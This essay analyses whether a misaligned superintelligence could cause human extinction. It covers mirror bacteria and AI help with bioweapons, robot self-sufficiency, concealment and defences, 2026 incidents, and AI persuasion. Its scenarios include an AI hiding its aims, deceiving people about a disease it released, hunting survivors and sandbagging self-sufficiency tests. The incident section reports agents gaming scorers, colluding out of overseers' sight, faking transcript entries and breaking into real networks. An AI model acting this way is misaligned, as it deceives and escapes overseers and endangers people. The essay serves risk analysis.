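The most serious scientific warning about an organism that could live almost everywhere concerns mirror organisms, which don't exist. Many molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution could not turn an existing organism into one, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at the same time.

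Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Some of the 38 scientists had previously hoped to make them, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill bacteria couldn't infect them, and many other predators might be unable to eat them.

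If that is right, mirror bacteria could spread through the environment and expose people to infection repeatedly. Adamala and colleagues couldn't rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". An island can turn away ships, but closed borders give much less protection against bacteria that live in wild animals and soil. The bacteria might also kill the crops islanders need. They would threaten refuges much more than an ordinary pandemic does, because all the refuges could fail for the same reason.

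Even so, the warning about mirror bacteria is of catastrophe, not the death of every human. According to the longer technical report behind it, quoted by Hanks in The Debrief, the bacteria "may directly drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction". Humans are among the species least vulnerable to extinction because they are numerous, widespread and able to change what they eat.

The scientists also think that possible countermeasures might offer "some limited or localized protection", but not enough to prevent widespread harm. John Glass, one of the group, told Scientific American that none of them had found a countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Local protection would do little for the world's forests, but it might save a few thousand people if they could also grow food in the protected area, though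 nobody knows how long they could keep doing so.

The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington, a critic of the warning about mirror bacteria, argues that the bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and wouldn't survive well. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an October 2026 overview, agrees that they would start with fewer nutrients they could use. Adamala and colleagues think the lack of predators might make up for that. If Ellington is right, a superintelligence would gain little from building mirror bacteria unless it could overcome their disadvantage.

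The other objection is about feasibility. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Adamala and colleagues largely agree. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away and would take large investments. But both judgements are about human research, so they offer some reassurance about the next few years and much less about an AI that could do decades of research quickly, if it can get round the need for experiments.

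Scientists hadn't settled the question by 2026. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a two-day workshop in Washington in September 2025. Attendees disagreed about how the immune system would respond to mirror organisms and whether the organisms could survive outside a laboratory, and one said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was missing. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested the workshop. Its advisory committee consists of eleven of the scientists behind the original warning, but critics including Ellington also took part in the workshop.

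Researchers can study some of these questions without making anything alive. Existing experiments show that mirror proteins don't reliably trigger antibodies, which supports the warning. But a whole bacterium would present the immune system with many kinds of molecules at once, and nobody has tested how the immune system would respond. Attendees suggested that researchers agree on a set of mirror components and test them in animals or small lab-grown tissues. If the immune system recognised a wide range of them, the case for concern would be much weaker.

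Governments and scientific bodies have mostly favoured prevention while this uncertainty lasts. In a brief published through United Nations University, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board considers mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs, low-risk, but thinks self-replicating mirror life could be catastrophic for humanity. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* (February 2026), the scientists who issued the warning believe nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria. Such agreements can restrain researchers who share the concern, but a misaligned AI would have no reason to follow them.

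### What AI adds today

There is still little direct evidence on whether AI helps people do biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public experiment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The others had only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that represented parts of the work of producing a virus. The AI models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

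Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a small harm) to 2.62 (a large benefit). Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, probably because people learn manual skills more easily by watching someone.

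So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also got a working laboratory and its materials, which someone starting from nothing wouldn't have. The results are good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but they provide little evidence about skilled people or later models.

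Anthropic's assessment a year later was more worrying. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The assessment is compatible with the trial, because an expert can notice when a model is wrong and knows what to ask next. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

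Officials and specialists disagree about what such results mean. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes another series of RAND exercises, in which 119 participants responded to a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Their advice depended on whether they thought AI made existing threats somewhat worse or changed them completely. They gave the highest priority to better surveillance and early warning.

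The most careful numerical estimates concern disasters far smaller than extinction. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) puts the current chance that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic at about 0.15% a year. He thinks this might rise to about 1%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%, if AI gave many more science graduates the necessary skills and helped them plan, and nobody took precautions. Eleven expert reviewers and forecasters gave a median of 0.6% for the same case.

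Righetti assumes that such an epidemic would kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. Even the upper figure is about 0.12% of humanity. His estimates are a strong reason to take precautions against AI-assisted attacks, but multiplying them by some small number would not give a probability of extinction, because the disasters he studied are far too small for the refuges to matter.

Estimates of the risk of extinction from engineered diseases vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered the risk extremely low but couldn't exclude it, while the philosopher Toby Ord gave a figure as high as 1 in 30 over the next century. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which includes a collapse from which survivors never recover, so the chance that nobody survives should be lower.

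### From novices to a superintelligence

The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't put an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do, because a superintelligence could hire experts or direct laboratory robots instead of relying on undergraduates. Righetti's estimate doesn't set a limit either. It depends heavily on how few people both want to start an epidemic and are able to, but a misaligned AI could have both the motive and the skill itself. Anthropic's threshold findings describe current models helping people, and could be out of date by the next generation of models.

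The history of natural disease is a limited guide to what a superintelligence could do, because no natural disease had a designer who wanted it to reach everyone or could study why earlier epidemics stopped. But greater intelligence wouldn't remove the distances between human populations, and even a small surviving fraction of billions would be many people, whoever the attacker was. The AI would also have to predict how billions of people would react to an unprecedented event, and a small test outbreak might warn them to close their borders.

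An AI would also have difficulty finding out where everyone is. It would know about most islands and settlements from shipping records and satellite images, but it might not know who had moved to a remote cabin last month or which fishing crew had decided not to come home. A more intelligent AI could infer more from the same records, but it still couldn't find people who left no trace in them.

The biggest difference is that a natural epidemic ends when it runs out of people to infect, whereas an AI could then search for the survivors. If 820,000 people were left and the AI found half of those remaining each year, it would take more than seven years to bring the number below 5,000 and about 20 years to reach the last person. In practice, the search would probably slow down, because the people who lasted longest would be the best hidden, and some would have children.

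The Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI that had already taken control would have that much time. Refuges might therefore only delay extinction. But an AI that used disease to win control would have to keep its computers, robots and power stations running through years of searching, after the disease had killed almost everyone who had maintained them.

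## Could machines keep running without people?

Computers need electricity, and people currently keep it flowing. An AI that killed everyone would soon stop running unless machines could take over from power-station crews, electricians, miners and chip makers. People depend on much of the same infrastructure, and losing it could kill billions.

### When industry stops

More than half of humanity lives in towns and cities, which need pumps for water and lorries for food. If electricity, transport and communications failed everywhere for a year, many of these people would die of thirst, hunger or disease.

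Food production would fall too, since synthetic fertiliser helps grow the food of roughly half the world's people. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2024) estimated that a worldwide loss of industry would cut maize, rice, soybean and wheat yields by 15–37% in the first year, while farmers still had some fuel, fertiliser and pesticide, and by 35–48% once those ran out. Some industrialised regions would lose up to 75%, but most African countries would lose much less, because their farmers already use less of these products.

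Half a harvest could feed more than half the population, because farmers now give about a third of the world's grain to animals. Moving food to the cities without fuel would be harder, but many people in the countryside could still eat. About a billion people were alive in 1800, when nobody had mains electricity and very few had engines. Hundreds of millions still have no electricity at home. Survivors would have better crops than farmers had in 1800, as well as tools and scrap metal left from before the collapse, although miners have already taken much of the coal and ore that was easiest to reach.

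Even if 95% of people died, about 410 million would be left, far more than the few thousand that the species would need to recover, by a cautious estimate. A worldwide loss of infrastructure would therefore cause civilization to collapse but would not cause extinction. It would also be a strange weapon for an AI to choose, since the AI would lose its own electricity.

### From the data centre to the mine

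Data centres and power grids depend on constant work by electricians, utility crews and cooling technicians (Fortune, 2026). If all these workers died, some parts of the system would fail much sooner than others.

Electricity would be the most urgent problem. A data centre's backup generators usually have enough fuel for a few days at most. Coal-fired power stations need regular deliveries and nuclear ones need operators, but dams and solar farms could run for longer unattended. Data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so a small part of the grid would be enough for them once all other demand stopped. But the grid would first have to survive that sudden drop in demand, and storms would still bring down power lines. The pumps and fans that cool the chips would also wear out, and the chips would then have to shut down.

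The chips might last for years. If 5% of them failed each year and the AI couldn't replace any, it would still have about 60% after a decade. So an AI wouldn't need a working chip factory on the day people died, but it would need to keep the power on and be confident that it could start making chips before it ran out of working ones.

Making chips may be the hardest part. It requires mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and printing circuits on them. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and it buys parts from thousands of suppliers. Much of the necessary knowledge also isn't written down. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, discusses this problem in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left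 behind all the machines and textbooks, he says, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine working.

His opponent in the debate, Ajeya Cotra, works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra defines a completely self-sufficient AI population as one that could make copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need to keep finding new sources of energy and materials, and to protect itself from geomagnetic storms and its own industrial pollution.

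By this definition, a very capable AI can still lack self-sufficiency. It might know how to run a power station, but if people had never given it robots to do the work, it would struggle to keep itself running after they died. Cotra also notes that AI systems could take over first, then become self-sufficient before killing their last human workers.

Machines could keep running without people even if they produced things inefficiently. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could produce anything on their own. Farming has not reached that point, because although tractors and combine harvesters do most of the heavy work, output would fall to zero without people to operate them. An AI that had just reached adequacy in chips and power would make both very slowly and wastefully. But if it had killed everyone, it would have no competitors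 to hurry it, and it would need only to produce chips and parts faster than the old ones failed.

### Waiting for robots

The slowest solution is for the AI to leave people alone until robots can do their jobs. In AI 2027, the AI gets its robots by helping people build factories, which they already want for profit and for an arms race. It uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to tell workers what to do, and most of the new factories are used to build more factories. Once the robot economy is as large as the human one, it can no longer rely on human suppliers for materials and energy, but by then it has built its own mining equipment and solar panels.

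Workers who follow instructions could speed up the early stages considerably. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast, describes superintelligences coaching unskilled people through construction work by phone. The AI would then need human labor before it needed robots, and there are already billions of people.

This approach takes years, and everyone would notice the factories, so the AI can hide only its intentions. People could still limit how independent the machines became, for example by requiring human crews at power stations, but any country that did so might fall behind its rivals.

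Cotra expects automation to spread quickly through the AI industry once systems can do the work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay it by more than a couple of years, since AI companies are keen to automate and face relatively little regulation. Reporting on robots has made Lee much more cautious. Six years before the debate, he wrote that simple delivery robots on wheels seemed about to appear everywhere. The company that made them has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why.

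### Keeping some people alive

An impatient AI could attack earlier and spare enough people to maintain its equipment. In the Sable story, the AI wants a disease that lets it choose whom to save. According to SuperSummary, a tenth of humanity has died six months after the outbreak, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. As more people die, factories build humanoid robots to replace them. Sable becomes superintelligent three years after its developer finished training it, so once superintelligent, it depends on people for less time than the AI in AI 2027 does.

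Everyone notices the disease but blames a researcher instead of Sable. The deception has to last until the survivors' work is no longer needed, because workers who knew the truth could refuse to repair anything.

Sable kills only a tenth of humanity at first, which matters because vital machines depend on people who know how to keep them working. Suppose five people can maintain one such machine, and each has an independent 10% chance of dying. The chance that all five die is one in 100,000. If each had a 90% chance of dying, the chance of losing all five would be 59%. A complex economy contains many such machines. An AI could reduce this danger by treating the right people first, but it would have to know who they were.

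One of the main disagreements between Cotra and Lee is over how many people a superintelligence would have to keep alive. Cotra suggests that an AI with millions of highly automated machines might need only thousands of people, wearing cameras and earpieces so that it could direct them. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, because the tasks that robots can't do are spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

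Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. An AI could plausibly bribe or coerce a thousand workers, but ten million workers scattered across the continents would need food, doctors and transport. The AI would therefore have to keep whole societies going, and people in those societies could organise against it.

### Doing without industry

A third option is to replace factories and mines with tiny machines that copy themselves using common materials, like those described in *AGI Ruin*. This would remove nearly the whole supply chain, and there might be little for people to notice.

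Once Sable becomes superintelligent, it develops its first molecular factories in about a week of experiments, and they may double as often as once an hour. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies says that Yudkowsky and Soares were trying to depict an "especially slow and comprehensible" expansion, so they think a real AI might need people for even less time than Sable does.

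AI 2027 describes a hypothetical artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the whole ocean in two months. The arithmetic is sound, since a cell a thousandth of a millimetre across would need about 88 doublings, or 44 days, to cover the ocean's surface. Real algae can also grow very fast, but they run out of nutrients long before they cover an ocean.

Cotra thinks technology of this kind might arrive before robots are good enough to run the economy. Lee doesn't rule it out, but suspects it could take decades to develop. They disagree partly about whether intelligence can replace experiments. If it mostly can't, the AI will need laboratories and a supply chain for years, so this option turns into one of the other two.

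### How fast a robot economy could grow

An AI that waits for robots might wait decades or only a few years, depending on how quickly robots can build more robots. Suppose a complete set of mines, power stations, factories and robots is worth $100 million and produces $80 million of goods a year, of which $10 million replaces worn-out equipment. If the other $70 million goes into building more of the same, the system grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. If people consume four-fifths of the output, or $64 million, only $6 million is left for growth after replacements, and doubling takes 12 years.

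Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made the general case for such growth in *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay for the research group Forethought. They describe three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then robot factories copy themselves about once a year, and eventually microscopic machines copy themselves in days or weeks.

The most detailed estimate is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. Binder starts from US government data on what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017 and what equipment each owned. He then models workers as robots and chips that the economy can manufacture. He uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

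He finds that it would double about once a year. Allowing for construction time raises the doubling time to somewhat under two years, and reinvesting only half the output gives a doubling time of 20 months. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, growth would hardly slow, because they make up a small part of total production. Binder argued on a Forethought podcast that it would still double roughly every year under heavy regulation.

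Growth would be slower at first because there are few robots and few tools for making them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the next. He thinks robot production could rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

This assumes an AI that can do any work a person can at a competitive cost, and Binder says current systems are nowhere near that. He is confident about the machinery, because people have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work since the late 1940s. By his calculation, a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker and ran around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

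Lee doubts that robots will be reliable enough. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Durability strongly affects how fast the number of robots can grow. If each robot's work produces one new robot a year and robots last ten years, their number doubles in about nine months. If they last two years, doubling takes about 17 months. If they last only one year, the new robots merely replace the old ones. Cheap repairs would help, but only if other robots could carry them out.

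Another objection is that machines may never learn certain tasks. Binder replies that this would matter less than people think, because workers who lost their jobs to machines could do the remaining tasks. If people were still necessary for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated those tasks too.

That is a good answer about economic growth, but it depends on the workers being alive. An economy in which people do one task in 20 could grow enormously and still stop if they all died. Binder's estimate is therefore much more useful for judging how quickly a self-sufficient industry could expand than for judging when industry will become self-sufficient. Lee expects machines to take over 95–99% of the work in many jobs while people do the rest, which would allow very rapid growth but leave an AI dependent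 on people.

### From thousands of robots to a billion

Going from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a month. People who expect monthly doubling may therefore think governments would have little time to react, while people who expect annual doubling can imagine several elections and many accidents during the growth.

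About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use worldwide at the end of 2024, but most are arms fixed in one place that repeat a programmed movement. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025 and how quickly production has been growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
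|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |

If production of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months, annual output would pass a million in about three years. Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because the numbers are still tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They ask instead what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027.

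A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest components would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Even if every reducer made today went into humanoid robots, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. Manufacturers might expand quickly under pressure, as they did during the Second World War, when the United States increased its production of fighter planes 2.8-fold a year. But the country took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing.

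Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. In AI 2027, robot production reaches a million a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028, two years earlier. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. But their figures show how much of the speed in AI 2027 has to come from superintelligent management.

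An AI might need far fewer than a billion robots. If it depends on 30 million people, in line with Cotra's guess, about seven million equally capable robots could replace them by working 168 hours a week instead of 40. At the plausible rate for 2030, factories would make that many in about a year. But Cotra's guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and nobody yet makes a robot with the hands and endurance of a human worker.

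The supply of chips and electricity would also have to keep up. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips for AI, and Cotra says it isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects in a year or two. That gives companies a strong reason to automate chip making, though Lee wonders whether the real shortage is of people with the right expertise. At today's efficiency, a thousand times as many data centres would use about 15 times as much electricity as the whole world generates. Robots could multiply a thousandfold only if chips became far more efficient or the rest of industry grew along with the robots.

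### Counting the people who are still necessary

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are mainly intuitions about how fast robots will improve. Cotra thinks software limits today's robots more than their bodies do, while Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Cotra also thinks AI could pick up factory workers' unwritten knowledge through training or by trial and error.

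Cotra and Lee broadly agree on what to watch. Lee would change his mind if companies started making large numbers of cheap, durable humanoid robots, even ones with poor hands. Cotra wants researchers to produce the first published map of everything that goes into making and running AI, record which tasks people still do, and track how many people could die today without affecting the AIs.

The share of tasks that machines can do without people would be the most useful single measure, but it could mislead. If a chip supply chain has 1,000 essential tasks and machines can do 990 of them, it is 99% automated and still can't run without people. Researchers would also need to know which tasks were left, how many people could do them, and how long stocks of spare parts would last if those people were gone. Needing people for ten tasks that come up once in ten years would protect humanity much less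 than needing them for one that comes up every day.

Without such measurements, people might not notice when AI stops needing them. *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a scenario in which this happens on an ordinary Tuesday. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining workers are replaceable. Companies would have little reason to find out, since they would keep their staff if the machines could only just manage alone.

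People could test whether machines can keep running without them, for example by running a data centre, its power station and a robot repair workshop for three months with nobody allowed inside. If the machines broke down within a week and couldn't recover, they would be far from self-sufficient. But a misaligned AI would have a reason to fail the test on purpose, so that people kept believing it needed them. Payrolls, robot shipments and repair records would be harder for it to falsify than its own performance.

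## Could the preparations stay hidden and unanswered?

A strike without governments' help needs far more secrecy than a robot economy that people build in the open. Someone has to buy equipment, run a laboratory, move money and recruit people without alarming anyone, which is why Vermeer's team made concealment one of its four requirements. Most covert scenarios also assume that defences stay about the same while the attacker improves.

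Even an AI far more intelligent than the people around it could leave records in places it doesn't control, such as a bank or a supplier's order book. Suppose a plan involves 200 purchases, payments and requests, and each has an independent 1% chance of making somebody suspicious. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But if only one suspicious person in ten works out what is going on, the chance that anyone discovers the plan is about 18%. An AI that hid its work inside a legitimate business could lower both figures.

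### Defences that improve too

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that AI 2027 gives its leading AI enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's abilities, including their defences, hardly change. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin leaves aside whether superintelligence will come soon or be dangerous by default.

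Buterin starts with the biological attack that ends the story. He guesses that cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected by a factor of three, and a simple boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so this reduction would bring the number down to one or fewer, and outbreaks would stop growing. But Buterin's full range is a 10- to 20-fold reduction, and measles would still spread at the low end. A disease designed to be more contagious might spread even at the high end.

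Sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment would also make it harder for a disease to spread worldwide unnoticed. Buterin accepts that nobody could install all this quickly today. But he argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put lamps, filters and sensors in buildings. He admits that his biological argument doesn't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he doubts that either would give an AI a sudden, complete victory.

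Buterin is also more hopeful about computer security than most specialists. Suppose a program has 50 serious flaws, and attacker and defender each find 90% of them independently. The attacker can expect to know of four or five that the defender has missed, and one may be enough. If better tools let the defender find 99.9%, the chance that the attacker knows of even one missed flaw falls below 5%. Buterin expects developers to reach something like this rate by checking their code with AI before they release it. He adds that if millions of superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario supposes.

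He wants people to have AI systems that run on their own devices and act in their interests, to protect them from manipulation. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from a slightly less capable AI. Only a few people would need this protection urgently, because in AI 2027 a small number of politicians, officials and company staff make the decisions that matter.

The defences don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already has a powerful position would lose a lot if an attack failed. Suppose it could get 95% of what it wants by staying peaceful, and nothing if it attacked and failed. It should then attack only if it is more than 95% sure of success. A good chance of partial failure could be enough to deter it.

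Buterin says this works only if local authorities outside the AI's control run physical security, the AI can't disable everyone's defences by hacking them, and it doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he also explains when defenders would fall behind for good. An AI that starts twice as strong as the others stays twice as strong if they all grow at the same steady exponential rate, but its lead widens if growth itself speeds up. In the worst case, a single breakthrough, such as nanotechnology, lets whoever makes it find all the other improvements first.

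### Who the defending AIs would work for

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replied to Buterin on LessWrong. His main objection is that nobody in the race ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the analyst on a person's phone would be misaligned too. In the same discussion, Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that the best AIs in the story belong to one coalition, which could fail to invent the defences or could supply versions that don't work. He doubted that more competition would help much, because hundreds of companies would still train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

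Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, thought that this sort of sabotage might expose the AI. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could visibly fund many good projects and neglect only the few that would stop it. Some employees would suspect it but couldn't convince enough of their colleagues. The committee in AI 2027 comes to ignore its warning in the same way. This is plausible as long as the company's leaders trust the AI, but Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if they distrusted it from the start.

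They also disagreed about how much a delay would matter. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs would lose if they were six months behind a misaligned one, and he expects the extra work of alignment to set a careful company back by more than three months. Davidson thinks six months would be fine, because building things in the physical world takes years. Both could be right about different scenarios. Defenders who start six months late would still have two and a half years if an attack takes three years to prepare, but no time if it takes a week.

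Attack can also take fewer resources than defence. Buterin would rather protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") than go after attackers, but Kokotajlo notes that we deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody could give everyone body armour. To protect a whole population, defenders have to cover every city, while an attacker can choose the weakest. To prevent extinction, though, defenders need to save only a few large groups of people, which reduces the attacker's advantage. Buterin's measures could therefore fail to prevent billions of deaths and still prevent extinction, unless the AI could find and kill the survivors later.

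Kokotajlo himself suspects that real events would be less "clean" than his story, and more like a war than a single biological strike. He still thinks people would probably lose to a superintelligence that the government trusted.

### Break-ins that people missed

In 2026 several AI systems broke into real computer networks without permission, which gives some direct evidence about how quickly people notice.

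The largest case happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. OpenAI meant to isolate the AI agents from one another and from the internet, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

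Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the answers, and the check they were trying to beat didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test. So the agents could work together in their hundreds and break into a company, but they badly misjudged their own situation.

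The agents also tried to falsify their records. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained faked entries, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigation covered mostly one week, and the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

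OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. An agent left the first message for others on 12 May, and an internal team noticed such activity later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what the messages meant. Their repairs unintentionally erased the agents' message board, but the agents had a new one within days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

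OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, beginning in April, in which Claude models broke into three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but had mistakenly left them connected. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, but the newest stopped. Another needed money for a phone number and tried several ways of getting it, but failed. Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

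The third case is the least serious but took the longest to deal with. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent read some non-public files but apparently no patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't tell the government until 10 September. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

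Documents that a minister released in November show that OpenAI had written to a mailbox for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that nobody at the agency looked at the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the email nine days after it arrived. The government's inquiry will also examine why its own systems missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

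| Incident | Break-in | Developer identified it | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

The Medicare break-in went unreported for 83 days. A strike that took a week to prepare would have been over long before then. The preparations in AI 2027 take about two and a half years, 11 times as long as that delay, so people would have many chances to notice them even if reports were similarly late. People would still have to understand what they saw, and OpenAI's staff had failed to do that even when they had an alarm and the agents' own messages to go on.

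This list can include only incidents that were discovered, and nobody knows how many others were not. The developers could also read detailed transcripts of what their agents had done, an advantage they might not have against a superintelligence. An AI that worked through human helpers would leave fewer such transcripts, though its helpers might tell someone.

The incidents are good evidence that AI systems can act without authorisation on computer networks and go unnoticed for months. But none of the agents had to run a laboratory, manage suppliers or keep people loyal for years, so the incidents are weak evidence that an AI system could hide a long physical project.

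### Winning people over

A plan that needs helpers or continued approval from officials depends on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion in four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

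The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then trained against the AI that had beaten them, but this didn't significantly improve their results. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

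The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information more quickly. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the trained debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its advantage over the debaters disappeared.

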